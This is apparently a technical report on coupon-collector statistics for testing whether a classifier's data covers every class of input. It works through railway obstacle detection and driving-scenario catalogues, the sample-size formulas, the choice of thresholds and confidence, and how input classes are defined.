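# Coupon-collector tests of whether a classifier has seen every relevant class of input

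## The question and the mathematics of collecting coupons

A coupon-collector test is a statistical check on whether a dataset contains every kind of input that a classifier will receive in use. The name comes from an old puzzle about how many packets a collector must buy to complete a set of cards. So far engineers have applied the idea mainly to automated driving and to obstacle detection for driverless freight trains, where a kind of input missing from the data can lead to a collision.

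Suppose a freight train's camera system has been trained to spot obstacles using pictures of cars, people and animals, and a storm brings down a tree across the track. Nothing in the training data looked like this, so nobody can predict what the system will report, and it may well report a clear track. Human drivers have trouble with trees too. *OSDaR23* (2023), which describes a public set of railway sensor recordings, gives 60 metres as the median distance at which people detect a tree from a train moving at 50 to 70 km/h. Brucker, Cramariuc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Local and Global Information in Obstacle Detection on Railway Tracks* that most research has trained railway detectors on a fixed set of categories, and that such detectors fail to generalise to obstacles outside the set. Because nobody can predict every possible obstacle, they use a network that learns what normal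 track looks like and flags whatever does not fit. A developer who stays with an ordinary classifier needs some idea of how likely it is that fallen trees, or another kind of obstacle, are still missing from the data.

### Labels and input classes

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as an image, and returns one label from a short fixed list. Developers can train one by supplying correctly labeled examples instead of writing the rules themselves. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The developers can then measure how often it is right on inputs like the examples, but they have no such measurement for inputs unlike any of them.

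The difference between labels and kinds of input is important. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) analyses a freight-train detector that has two labels, "obstacle" and "no obstacle", while the variety of concrete obstacles on a real track is infinite. A car, a cow and a fallen tree should all get the label "obstacle", but they look nothing alike in camera images, so a detector could recognise every car and every cow and still miss the tree. Reporting an obstacle as "no obstacle" is called a false negative.

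In this report, an input class is a group of inputs that the tester treats as one kind in the test. Fallen trees could be one, and in automated driving an input class is usually a type of traffic scenario, such as a lane change. The catalogue is the list of input classes the tester knows at a given moment. A tester who counted labels instead of input classes would finish almost at once without learning anything about fallen trees, because a handful of images normally includes both "obstacle" and "no obstacle".

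Harmless inputs also form classes. According to the survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), draft Swedish regulations suggest that a detector must reliably find a human-sized object on the track and ignore paper debris. Blowing paper is therefore an input class whose correct label is "no obstacle". Another country may set a different size threshold, which changes the correct labels for some objects even though the objects on the track are the same.

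### The operating distribution and independent draws

*System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) gives the example of a camera classifier whose developers expected only cars and pedestrians. In the example, 60% of the objects it encounters are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. These figures form an operating distribution, which is the probability of each kind of input where the system will be used. When an object is neither a car nor a pedestrian, the classifier's most likely output is "none".

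An operating distribution depends on where and how a detector is used. Fallen trees may be fairly common on a line through a forest and almost absent in a harbour yard. Nobody knows a real operating distribution exactly, and a developer can be wrong about it in two ways. The developer can have the share of pedestrians slightly off, which more observation will correct, or can leave out a whole kind of object. Gansch and Adee call this omission ontological uncertainty, and they argue that reducing it takes a more thorough analysis of the surroundings and an extension of the model.

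A draw is one input taken at random from the operating distribution. Draws are independent if the outcome of one does not affect the probabilities for the next, as with throws of a die. If a train's camera films a fallen tree for ten seconds, it produces hundreds of images of a single encounter, and counting each image as a separate draw would badly overstate the sample size. The formulas below all assume that draws are independent and that the probabilities stay the same from one draw to the next.

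### What a confidence figure means

Suppose fallen trees make up 1% of the obstacles that the train meets. Each random obstacle then has a 99% chance of being something else, and because the draws are independent, the probability that S draws contain no tree is 0.99^S. This falls just below 5% at 299 draws, so a tester who plans to look at 299 random obstacles has a 95% chance of seeing at least one fallen tree. This 95% is the plan's confidence, written τ, which is the probability that the planned sample would reveal what the tester is looking for.

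The confidence level describes how reliably the test plan detects a gap, not how likely a particular catalogue is to be complete. Suppose 100 development teams each run this test, 90 with a catalogue that lacks a class of exactly 1% probability and 10 with complete catalogues. About four or five of the 90 will see nothing new and pass. The 10 teams with complete catalogues will also pass, so nearly a third of the teams that pass will still have the gap. If only 10 of the 100 teams had started with the gap, well under 1% of those that passed would have it. The test has 95% confidence in both cases. Concluding that a catalogue is probably complete therefore also requires an estimate of how likely a gap was before testing.

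### Equally likely coupons

The coupon collector's problem is the question of how many random draws it takes to see every type at least once. Ferrante and Saltalamacchia (2014), in *The Coupon Collector's Problem*, trace it to Abraham de Moivre's *De Mensura Sortis* of 1708. Laplace, Euler and others added results for equally likely types, but the waiting time for types with unequal probabilities was not known until Hermann von Schelling obtained it in 1954.

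The equal case takes a few lines. Say there are N types, each with probability 1/N. The first draw is always new. Once the collector holds i − 1 types, N − i + 1 are still missing, so the next draw is new with probability (N − i + 1)/N, and the average wait for a new one is N/(N − i + 1) draws. Adding up these waits, from the first type to the last, gives the expected total:

$$E[T_N] = N\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

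Here $T_N$ is the number of draws needed to complete the collection. For N = 15, the bracket is about 3.32 and the expected wait is about 50 draws. Later types take much longer to collect. On average, the first eight types take about 11 draws in total, while the fifteenth alone takes 15.

Fifty draws would be a poor plan for a tester, however, because the collection is still incomplete after 50 draws about 40% of the time. The waiting time varies a lot from one attempt to the next: from the variance formulas in Doumas and Papanicolaou (2012), in *The Coupon Collector's Problem Revisited*, its standard deviation for 15 equal types works out at about 17 draws. To have all 15 types with 95% probability takes about 85 draws. That figure comes from a limit law, which the lecture notes University of Illinois' *Occupancy II* prove: as N grows, the probability that the collection is still incomplete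 after N ln N + cN draws approaches

$$1 - \exp(-e^{-c})$$

Setting this to 5% gives c ≈ 2.97, and for N = 15 about 85 draws. The exact answer is 83, so the law is close even for a fairly small N. Once the chance of an incomplete collection is small, every N additional draws divide it by roughly 2.7.

### Unequal coupons

Obstacles on a railway are not equally likely, and neither are traffic scenarios. Write $p_j$ for the probability of type j. The expected wait is now an integral:

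$$E[T_N] = \int_0^\infty \left[1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N}\left(1 - e^{-p_j t}\right)\right] dt$$

The derivation in Ferrante and Saltalamacchia assumes that draws arrive at random moments, on average one per unit of time. The waiting time for the first draw of type j is then exponentially distributed, and type j has turned up by time t with probability $1 - e^{-p_j t}$. The waiting times for different types are also independent, which they are not when measured in number of draws, because a draw that yields a cow cannot also yield a tree. The probability that every type has turned up by time t is therefore the product of the separate probabilities. The integral adds up the probability that some type is still missing at each moment, which gives the average time to completion. Since draws arrive at an average rate of one per unit of time, this equals the average number of draws.

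An average is again too little for planning. A tester wants the probability of having every type after S draws, and for that there is an exact formula, a rearrangement of one that Doumas and Papanicolaou give:

$$P(T_N \le S) = \sum_{J \subseteq \{1,\dots,N\}} (-1)^{|J|}\left(1 - \sum_{j \in J} p_j\right)^{S}$$

J runs through every subset of the types, including the empty one, and |J| is the number of types in it. The bracket raised to the power S is the probability that S draws miss every type in J. The formula uses inclusion–exclusion. It starts from 1 and subtracts each type's probability of being missing. This subtracts the cases in which two types are missing twice, so the formula adds the pairs back, then corrects for triples, and so on. For 15 equal types and 83 draws, the sum begins 1 − 0.0489 + 0.0007, and its total is 0.952.

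The trouble is the number of subsets. Fifteen types have 32,768 and thirty have more than a billion. Abraham, Feldman and Yaakobi (2026), in *Analyzing Collection Strategies*, repeat an old complaint from a researcher who applied the problem: beyond 30 or so coupons it no longer mattered whether one knew the probabilities, since they were useless for computing anything. Their own algorithms give the exact mean and variance of the waiting time. When all types are equally likely, many subsets or states are interchangeable and the work shrinks enormously. But a tester with a confidence target needs the whole distribution of the waiting time, and for that an approximation is usually the sensible choice:

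$$P(T_N \le S) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{N}\left(1 - e^{-p_j S}\right)$$

This is the product from the integral with the number of draws S in place of the time t, and a spreadsheet can compute it for hundreds of types. For 15 equal types, it gives 94.2% at 83 draws, compared with the exact figure of 95.2%, and reaches 95% at about 85 draws. The error matters less as types get rarer and samples get larger, as they are in safety work.

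### Why the rarest type governs the wait

In the train example, there might be 15 kinds of obstacle, with fallen trees having a probability of 1% and the other 14 kinds sharing the remaining 99% equally. The integral then gives an expected wait of about 110 draws for a complete collection, compared with 50 when all 15 kinds are equally likely. For a 95% chance of a complete collection, the tester needs 299 draws, compared with 83 in the equally likely case.

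The number is still 299, the same as when the tester was waiting only for a fallen tree, because the other 14 kinds add nothing to it. By the time a tree has probably appeared, each of the common kinds has turned up about twenty times, and the chance that any of them is still missing is a few in a billion. Their factors in the product formula are all practically equal to 1, so only the tree's factor affects the result. If trees were ten times rarer, the 95% figure would be about ten times larger.

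This holds as long as one type is clearly rarer than the rest. When several types are about equally rare, any of them may come last, and seeing them all takes longer than seeing a particular one. With 15 equally likely types, a 95% chance of seeing a particular type requires 44 draws, while a 95% chance of seeing all 15 requires 83.

*New results on a generalized coupon collector problem using Markov chains* (Anceaume, Busnel and Sericola, 2014) proves that equal probabilities minimise the expected number of draws and, for any number of draws, the chance that the collection is still incomplete. So no operating distribution over 15 classes allows a 95% chance of completeness with fewer than 83 draws. The paper also covers draws that yield nothing of interest, called null coupons. When the other types are equally likely, the expected number of draws without null coupons is divided by the probability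 that a draw is not null. If nine out of ten random views from the train show an empty track, the average number of draws needed to see 15 equally likely kinds of obstacle rises from about 50 to about 500.

### What the textbook problem leaves open

The developer cannot yet tell from these formulas whether a kind of obstacle is missing. The formulas require N and every $p_j$, and the developer's values for these leave out any class that nobody has thought of. If the developer uses the catalogued classes and their observed frequencies, those frequencies add up to 1, so anything outside the catalogue has probability zero. The calculation therefore assumes that the catalogue is complete, which is what the developer hoped to check, and gives only the number of draws needed to see all the catalogued classes again.

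Testing for "every" class is also difficult because, as Ferrante and Saltalamacchia note, a very rare coupon can push the expected wait towards infinity. A class that occurs once in a billion inputs still counts as a class, but no sample of practical size will reliably contain it. A usable test therefore needs a rarity threshold below which the tester stops looking for missing classes.

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) dealt with both difficulties for driving scenarios in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* They added one hypothetical class to the catalogue, assumed a probability $p_{new}$ for it, and calculated how many draws would probably have revealed it. They simulated the draws because they believed that no analytical solution existed for the probability of a complete collection, although the inclusion–exclusion formula is one. Gleirscher and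 colleagues applied the method to the neural network in their obstacle detector for freight trains, where the hypothetical class is a set of obstacle images that the network wrongly labels "no obstacle".

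## Setting the target and calculating how many inputs are needed

Hauer and colleagues wanted a rule for when a manufacturer can stop collecting driving data. Manufacturers test automated driving systems largely in simulation, with scenarios generated from a list of types such as free driving, a lane change, another car cutting in and emergency braking. The list can always grow, because anyone can invent another type by putting something new on the road, such as a kangaroo. Manufacturers also cannot wait for accidents to reveal the missing types. Hauer and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 6.61 billion kilometres of driving on German motorways to meet a single fatal-accident situation.

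Their test checks only whether the list of types is complete. They don't address whether each type has had enough test cases.

### The procedure

Scenario types are the input classes here, and a draw is one recorded scenario. The tester sorts R recorded scenarios into N classes, counts them, and divides each count by R to get estimated probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$. To make room for an unknown class, the tester adds a hypothetical one with probability $p_{new}$ and shrinks all the others in proportion:

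$$p'_j = (1 - p_{new})\,p_j$$

With $p_{new}$ = 0.001, a class that made up 2.5% of the recordings drops to 2.4975%.

The next step is a simulation in which a computer draws classes at random from the extended list until every class, including the hypothetical one, has come up. It records the number of draws and starts another round. Hauer and colleagues use the rough mean and standard deviation from the first 1,000 rounds to calculate how many rounds they need to estimate the mean to within about 1%. If a single rare class determines the number of draws, the standard deviation is about as large as the mean, and the calculation gives (1.96/0.01)², or roughly 38,000 rounds. The tester then finds the smallest number of draws, S, within which a share τ of the rounds finished.

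In the last step, the tester compares S with R. If R is larger than S and no new class has turned up, the tester can stop collecting. If R is smaller, the tester keeps collecting and adds any new class to the catalogue before the next calculation.

The number of inputs can be calculated without simulation. *Scenario-Based Risk Certificates for Multi-Property Vulnerability Discovery in Parametric MDPs* (Chi, Turrini and colleagues, 2026) uses the inclusion–exclusion formula instead to calculate how many random tests will expose several kinds of fault in systems such as network protocols. It also gives a stopping rule that limits the expected number of undiscovered faults and requires only the probability of hitting each one. The same rule works for scenario classes. The sum of $(1 - p'_j)^S$ over all classes, including the hypothetical one, is the expected number still missing after S draws,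 and the probability that any class is missing is at most that sum.

### The experiment and a one-line check

Hauer and colleagues tried the procedure on four distributions of scenario types. Three are fictional. Number 3 comes from a published analysis of driving data from the U.S. Department of Transportation, whose authors had defined six types by hand. Distributions 1 and 3 represent the state of a collection after 1,000 scenarios, and distributions 2 and 4 the state after 50,000. For each one they tried three values of $p_{new}$ and two of τ, and they repeated every calculation 30 times. These are the sample sizes for τ = 0.95:

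| Distribution | Known types | Rarest known type | $p_{new}$ = 0.001 | $p_{new}$ = 0.0001 | $p_{new}$ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highway | 15 | 0.025 | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| 2, highway | 45 | 0.003 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| 3, city | 6 | 0.0019 | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
| 4, city | 30 | 0.0001 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Formula below | – | – | 2,994 | 29,956 | 299,572 |

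The last row takes no simulation at all. If the hypothetical class is much rarer than every known one, it alone governs the wait, as the fallen tree did among 15 kinds of obstacle. Setting the probability of missing it, $(1 - p_{new})^S$, equal to 1 − τ and solving for S gives

$$S = \frac{\ln(1-\tau)}{\ln(1-p_{new})}$$

For small $p_{new}$, the number of inputs needed is very nearly 3/$p_{new}$ at 95% and 4.6/$p_{new}$ at 99%. The formula does not include the number of known types, which is why 15 and 45 highway types need practically the same sample size. Hauer and colleagues report this as one of their two main findings.

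Most of the table agrees with the formula to within about 2%. Distribution 3 needs slightly more inputs at $p_{new}$ = 0.001 because its rarest known type, at 0.0019, is less than twice as common as the hypothetical one and is occasionally the last to appear. Allowing for that type raises the calculated number to about 3,050, which is well within the scatter of the simulations.

The two highway figures at $p_{new}$ = 0.00001, however, are about 11% higher than the formula gives, as are their counterparts for τ = 0.99 (510,755 and 512,982, compared with 460,515). Chance cannot explain the gap, because repeated runs for those entries differed by less than 1%. The known types cannot explain it either, because even the rarest is hundreds of times more common than the hypothetical one. Using 0.000009 instead of 0.00001 would closely reproduce all four figures, so a rounding error in the input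 is a plausible cause, though Hauer and colleagues do not comment on the discrepancy. A tester should use the formula's figure of 299,572.

Distribution 4 departs from the formula for a better reason. Fifteen of its known types have probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005, so it needs 46,007 draws even when the hypothetical type has a probability of 0.001 and would normally turn up within the first 3,000. A single type at 0.0001 would need 29,956 draws. The reported figure is what one would expect from about five such types, because each has a 1% chance of still being missing after 46,000 draws, which makes about 5% together. When the hypothetical type also has a probability of 0.0001, there are six such types, and S rises only slightly, to 47,876. At 0.00001 the hypothetical type is again the rarest by a wide margin, and the formula holds.

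The fictional distributions illustrate the arithmetic better than they illustrate how a real collection would grow. Distribution 2 is meant to show distribution 1 after more driving has added 30 types, each with a probability of at least 0.003. Together these types make up at least 9% of all scenarios, so the chance that 1,000 independent draws would contain none of them is about 1 in 10⁴¹. A real collection could develop like that only if the early recordings were not random draws from the same traffic, in which case none of these sample sizes would apply.

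*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) repeated the calculation on classes that a neural network had formed from drone recordings of German motorways, using the same three values of $p_{new}$ and catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 classes. At $p_{new}$ = 0.00001, the number of samples was between 296,292 and 301,999, again close to the formula. At 0.001, it rose from 3,853 for the smallest catalogue to 29,986 for the middle one, because splitting the same recordings into more classes makes some classes very rare.

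They call their figures approximate because they stopped at 100,000 simulation rounds, when the rule for the number of rounds seemed to require trillions. They probably got trillions by reading the permitted error as 0.01 of a draw, when Hauer and colleagues meant 1% of the mean. For an error of 1% of the mean, 100,000 rounds were more than enough.

### What the test requires of data already in hand

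Developers usually come to this calculation with a dataset that they already have, so the practical question is whether R recorded scenarios suffice. The product formula from the previous section answers it directly. Set S equal to R, and let $n_j$ be the number of recordings in class j. The estimated probability of that class is $n_j/R$, so the expected number of times it would appear in another R draws is simply $n_j$. The data pass if

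$$\left(1 - e^{-R\,p_{new}}\right)\prod_{j=1}^{N}\left(1 - e^{-n_j}\right) \ge \tau$$

(The rescaling of the known probabilities changes each $n_j$ by a factor of 1 − $p_{new}$, which is too little to matter.)

Only the first factor still depends on the size of the dataset. A class with one recording contributes a factor of 0.632, and a class with two contributes 0.865. No factor can be larger than 1, so a single class with one or two recordings makes the test fail at 95%, however much other data there is. For example, a developer with a million recorded scenarios fails if kangaroos are a separate class and only one recording shows a kangaroo.

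A class with three recordings contributes a factor of 0.9502, barely above 95%, so all the other factors together must exceed 0.9997. R$p_{new}$ must then reach about 8.4 instead of the usual 3, which takes nearly three times as much data for the same threshold. Two classes with three recordings each miss the 95% target. If the target is 99%, one class with only four recordings is enough to miss it.

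Distribution 4 shows how much this can differ from the original question. Its 50,000 scenarios would include about five recordings of each of its rarest types. Five factors of 0.9933 multiply to 0.967, so the data pass at 95% and fail at 99%, in line with the simulated requirement of 62,250 samples. They fail at 99% even for $p_{new}$ = 0.001, although the probability that 50,000 draws would miss an unknown type that common is only about 2 in 10²².

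The calculation fails because the product is the probability that a new sample of the same size would contain all the known classes again, along with the hypothetical one. The test doesn't need to find the known classes again, but Hauer and colleagues kept them in the calculation when they added the hypothetical one. This makes no difference if all the known classes are common, but it determines the result if the data contain only one or two kangaroos. A developer could then reverse the result, without any change in what happens on the road, by classifying the kangaroos as "animals".

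Only the first factor matters for whether a class is missing, so the condition reduces to R ≥ ln(1 − τ)/ln(1 − $p_{new}$). Low counts still deserve attention, because a sample with many classes seen only once suggests that more such classes remain unseen. This calls for a separate estimate of the total probability of all unseen classes, which one hypothetical class cannot represent. It is better to report this estimate separately from the test for a missing class, because a single combined number could fail for either reason.

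Hauer and colleagues let data collection end if R exceeds S and no new type has appeared while the R samples were collected. In their worked example, however, the catalogue comes from those same samples, so every type in it was new at some point. Fixing the catalogue first and then counting fresh draws is cleaner. If a new class appears, the tester adds it to the catalogue and restarts the count.

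Starting again after each discovery matters if more than one class is missing. Suppose two are missing, each with a probability of exactly $p_{new}$. If a tester finds one, adds it and carries on to the planned total of S draws, at least one of the two will still be missing at the end nearly 10% of the time. If the tester restarts after each discovery, this happens about 5% of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the corresponding rule for road tests of automatic emergency brakes. If the car brakes without cause before the planned distance is complete, the test has failed. The engineers must not simply extend it, because every extension gives an inadequate system another chance to pass by luck.

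### Reading a pass correctly

Distribution 2 has 50,000 samples and needs 46,561 for $p_{new}$ = 0.0001 and τ = 0.99, so it passes. Hauer and colleagues conclude that "with a probability of 99% there exists no new scenario" at least that common. The calculation does not support this, because τ measures how reliably the test plan would detect a missing type, not how likely the catalogue is to be complete. If a type with a probability of 0.0001 or more were missing from the catalogue, a sample of the planned size would have failed to include it at most 1% of the time.

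As with the 100 development teams, the chance that a gap remains depends on how likely it was beforehand. Write a for the probability, before the test, that a type of exactly 0.0001 is missing from the catalogue, and m for the probability that the sample misses it. After a pass, the probability that the type is missing is

$$\frac{a\,m}{a\,m + (1 - a)}$$

For 50,000 draws, m is 0.0067, so a pass lowers the probability of a gap from 50% to about 0.7%, or from 90% to nearly 6%.

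The published wording is correct if we assume a flat prior, meaning that before the test, the missing type's probability was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. After 50,000 draws without the type, the chance that its probability is above 0.0001 is then 0.7%, almost exactly the same as m. Betschinske and colleagues point out that in road tests, too, a flat prior gives the same test distance as the ordinary calculation. But a flat prior is a strange belief for an engineer to hold about a gap in a scenario catalogue. Someone would almost certainly have noticed a type that makes up half of all traffic, so most of the suspicion should fall on rare ones.

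Other work using the method has adopted the looser reading. Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from a test that finds no new class that the original set of classes is complete "with the given confidence level", without repeating the limit on rarity in that sentence. Roßberg and colleagues explicitly reverse the reasoning and say that a dataset of the required size contains, with confidence τ, all classes more frequent than $p_{new}$. A poster by Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2026), with the same title as their paper, keeps that wording.

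Claiming to have seen "all" classes raises a second difficulty, because the calculation included only one hypothetical class. If ten classes are missing from the catalogue and each has a probability of exactly $p_{new}$, a sample sized to include one such class with 95% probability will contain all ten only about 60% of the time. It will almost certainly contain at least one, which is enough to show that the catalogue was incomplete.

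### Choosing the rarity threshold

Everything so far takes $p_{new}$ and τ as given, as Hauer and colleagues do. They write that suitable values are difficult to choose in advance and leave the question to further research. The values in their table are meant to show the effect of each parameter.

Roßberg and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that $p_{new}$ should always be smaller than the probability of any known class. They reason, as do Hauer and colleagues, that a more common class would have turned up already. The rule works badly for setting a safety target. The rarest type in distribution 1 has a probability of 0.025, so a threshold of 0.02 would satisfy the rule, and 149 draws would be enough for 95%. The test would then have little chance of finding a missing type that made up 0.2% of motorway traffic. If instead some class has a single recording, the rule requires $p_{new}$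 to be below 1/R. At that threshold, R draws have less than a 63.3% chance of finding the missing class, so the data can never pass. The threshold should depend on how much harm a missing class could do, but in both cases the rule bases it on the classes already in the catalogue.

Safety engineers have a standard way of reasoning from harm to test length. ISO 21448 is the international standard for road-vehicle hazards that arise without any component breaking down, for example because a sensor cannot recognise something. It distinguishes the acceptance criterion, which expresses the absence of unreasonable risk, from the validation target, a value that the developer uses to argue that the criterion is met (*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, 2026). *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026)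 describes how developers break a global criterion down into targets for individual classes of scenario. The threshold $p_{new}$ can serve as another such target, for the class of scenarios that nobody has listed.

The acceptance criterion often comes from accident statistics. In the standard's example of an emergency brake, as Betschinske and colleagues explain it, unwarranted braking must not be more frequent than the rear-end collisions that human drivers cause. The engineers divide the total distance driven in a year by the number of such collisions and may add a safety factor. They then allow for the fact that most unwarranted braking hurts nobody. Applied to a missing input class, the same reasoning gives

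$$p_{new} = \frac{A}{r\,m\,h}$$

Now A is the tolerable rate of harm per hour, r the number of inputs per hour, m the share of inputs from the missing class that the classifier gets wrong, and h the probability that a wrong answer leads to harm. The product $r p_{new}$ is the rate per hour of inputs from the missing class, and multiplying it by m and h gives the rate of harm per hour.

The freight-train detector has published figures to put in. Gleirscher and colleagues take $10^{-7}$ per hour as the tolerable rate at which the obstacle detection may report a clear track when there is an obstacle. They justify this level by noting that a freight-train collision endangers fewer people than one involving a passenger train. For the frequency of obstacles or degraded images they use two per 24 hours. The tolerable rate already refers to the wrong report itself, so h is 1. In the worst case the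 detector misses every member of the unknown class, so m is 1 as well. Then

$$p_{new} = \frac{10^{-7}}{2/24} = 1.2 \times 10^{-6}$$

A missing class may thus account for about one obstacle in 830,000. For 95% confidence, the developer needs about 2.5 million independent obstacles. At two a day, one train would take about 3,400 years to encounter that many, and a fleet of 1,000 trains would take more than three years.

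A developer can reduce the number of obstacles needed by showing that m is smaller. If the detector misses only half of the unfamiliar obstacles, the threshold doubles and the sample halves. Redundancy could reduce the number far more. The design of Gleirscher and colleagues has three modules with two detection channels each, and on their calculation it comfortably meets the tolerable rate even if each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If a missing class could account for that entire 4%, the formula would give a sample of only 74 obstacles, compared with 2.5 million. This reduction depends on the assumption that the channels fail independently. That may be reasonable for random errors, but it is much harder to defend for a kind of obstacle that was absent from every channel's training data. A developer who wants the larger threshold has to show that the channels do not share this weakness.

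The target may also need to be lower than the simple formula gives. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) criticises the standard's example for treating one hazardous behaviour as the only cause of a given harm. The paper describes a car driving behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The car may follow too closely because it does not detect the ice properly, or it may react to falling ice with a poor evasive manoeuvre. Either can lead to ice striking the car, so the developer has to add the two risks before comparing them with the criterion. The freight train's $10^{-7}$ likewise has to cover errors on familiar obstacles, sensor faults and all other causes. If the developer reserves a tenth of it for missing classes, $p_{new}$ falls to $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ and the sample grows to 25 million.

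Putze and colleagues also object that the standard treats the conditional probabilities as known from field data, although they depend on the system. For example, a car that can drive itself only behind another vehicle will meet more trucks with ice on them than one that can also drive itself with no vehicle ahead. The same objection applies to the factors r, m and h, because a change of route or software can alter all three.

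An average over all operation may also be too coarse. If 1% of obstacles occur in storms, 1% of those are fallen trees, and none occur in calm weather, the overall probability of a fallen tree is 0.0001. A test with $p_{new}$ = 0.001 would probably not find them, although the probability that an obstacle in a storm is a fallen tree is ten times that threshold. None of the work on performance targets reviewed in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. Where conditions differ this much, the developer should set a threshold for each and sample them separately.

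### Choosing the confidence

Raising the confidence takes few extra draws compared with lowering the threshold. Going from 95% to 99% confidence takes 54% more draws, whereas making $p_{new}$ ten times smaller takes ten times as many. ISO 21448 doesn't prescribe a confidence level. According to Betschinske and colleagues, its example uses 67%, and raising that to 99% would take more than four times the distance. They warn that lowering the confidence without good justification could count as negligence.

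For a given sample size, a higher confidence level also means a higher threshold. A sample of 50,000 draws without a new class supports a threshold of 0.00006 at 95% confidence and 0.000092 at 99%. A developer who picks the pair after seeing the data can choose whichever sounds better, so both values should be written into the plan before sampling starts.

The choice of τ depends on how probable a gap was before the test and how probable a gap the developer will accept after a pass. Suppose one in five comparable catalogues has turned out to lack a class whose probability is 0.0001. A pass at 95% then leaves a probability of about 1.2% that this catalogue lacks such a class. If the developer wants that below 0.1%, the formula for a pass requires m to be no more than 0.4%. That means a τ of 99.6%, which takes about 55,200 draws instead of 29,956.

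Betschinske and colleagues find no standard method for turning expert knowledge or earlier test results into a starting probability such as one in five. They caution that even small changes to a system can make experience with its predecessors unrepresentative. A developer without such experience can still repeat the calculation with several starting values and choose a τ high enough for the most pessimistic one that the safety assessor considers realistic.

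## Deciding what counts as an input class

The threshold $p_{new}$ and the confidence τ both refer to the probability of drawing a class, so neither means anything until the tester has decided which inputs belong to the same class. A railway developer could file a picture of a fallen birch under "trees", "vegetation" or "large objects on the track". If the catalogue already has a class for large objects, the birch is not new and the count continues. If it has only cars, people and animals, the picture shows that the catalogue was incomplete.

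The coupon calculation needs a partition, a division of all inputs into classes such that every input belongs to exactly one class. Engineers can list the classes from experience, derive them from a structured description of where the system will operate, or use a program to group recorded data.

### Lists written by experts

Experts in industry commonly write the list of scenario types by hand, according to *Clustering Traffic Scenarios Using Mental Models as Little as Possible* (Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2020). They can overlook a type or divide traffic unsuitably. One expert might group all scenarios that contain a lane change into one type, while another makes a separate type for lane changes to the right in front of another vehicle.

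An expert list can also make it impossible to find new classes. Analysts defined the six city types in distribution 3 of the previous section by hand, then mapped the recordings to them. If every recording has to be assigned to one of those types, collecting more recordings cannot reveal a seventh. Hauer and colleagues remark in their 2019 paper that this method prevents the discovery of new scenarios.

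### Tags and ontologies

A tag is a label for one feature of a scenario, such as a truck nearby or a vehicle ahead in the left lane. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) uses 18 tags and ten scenario categories to describe the traffic in highD, a public set of drone recordings of German motorways. Each of the 180 pairs of tag and category occurred at least 12 times, so by the paper's measure coverage is 100% when ten examples of each pair are required. The measure includes only tagged features, so an untagged one, such as an animal on the motorway, would not change the score.

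Another measure in the same paper is more useful for finding gaps: the share of all moments in the recordings that fall within at least one of the ten categories, which was about 75%. In the remaining moments, no nearby vehicle was doing anything that a category described, or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues point out that adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would raise the figure to 100%, as would adding two very broad categories for driving on and off motorways. The uncovered 25% is valuable for a coupon test because a missing class would turn up there, and a broad catch-all category would hide it.

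The ten categories can overlap, so they do not form a partition. For example, the car ahead can brake while another car overtakes. A tester could make every combination of tags its own class, but 18 yes-or-no tags have 262,144 combinations, more than the roughly 237,000 scenarios in the experiment.

An ontology organises such features more strictly, by listing the kinds of thing that can occur where the system operates, with their properties and relations. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of people in street scenes, whose properties include sex, age and height. The designer divides each property into ranges, such as heights from 1.65 to 1.80 metres. Each combination of one range from every property defines a cell, and the cells together form a partition. Here too the number of cells grows quickly. Ten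 properties with four ranges each make more than a million cells.

Wiesbrock and Großmann suggest that the tester stop dividing when every input in a cell should have the same probability of making the classifier fail. They call this the uniformity hypothesis. If a detector finds tall and short adults equally easily, there is no reason to separate them. The rule usefully ties the classes to the classifier's performance, but it is hard to check. They calculate that testing a claimed failure rate of 5% to within half a percentage point takes more than 9,326 tests in a single cell, even with a 20% chance of error in either direction. Those tests would measure only the cell's average failure rate, which could conceal an easy half and a difficult half. Rare cells will never have so many examples, so the tester usually has to judge uniformity from knowledge of the sensors and the objects.

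An ontology alone also gives no frequencies. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024) argue in *Probabilistically Extended Ontologies* that it may help check whether training data are complete, but it cannot show whether they are representative. They therefore attach a probability to every cell, using public statistics and estimates, and model dependencies such as the one between age and height. They tried this on a pedestrian classifier with a stated accuracy of about 95.5%. They report that accuracy differed clearly from that figure on test sets where all combinations were equally likely. It was closer on test sets that followed the estimated frequencies of single properties, and closest on those that also followed the dependencies.

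These estimates help measure accuracy, but they cannot reveal a missing class. An expert who has not thought of fallen trees will not assign them a probability, and an ontology that covers only people and vehicles has no cell for them.

### Clusters learned from data

Clustering programs group recordings by similarity, so they can find types that no expert has listed. Hauer, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues clustered two highD recordings, one with 346 cars on a two-lane carriageway and one with 414 cars on three lanes. They described each car's trip only by its distances to eight neighbouring vehicles over time. A standard quality score was highest for two clusters, which on the two-lane road only separated left-lane cars from right-lane cars. Many larger numbers of clusters scored about equally well. The researchers therefore looked for the point where adding clusters stopped improving the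 fit much, which gave 57 clusters for two lanes and 78 for three.

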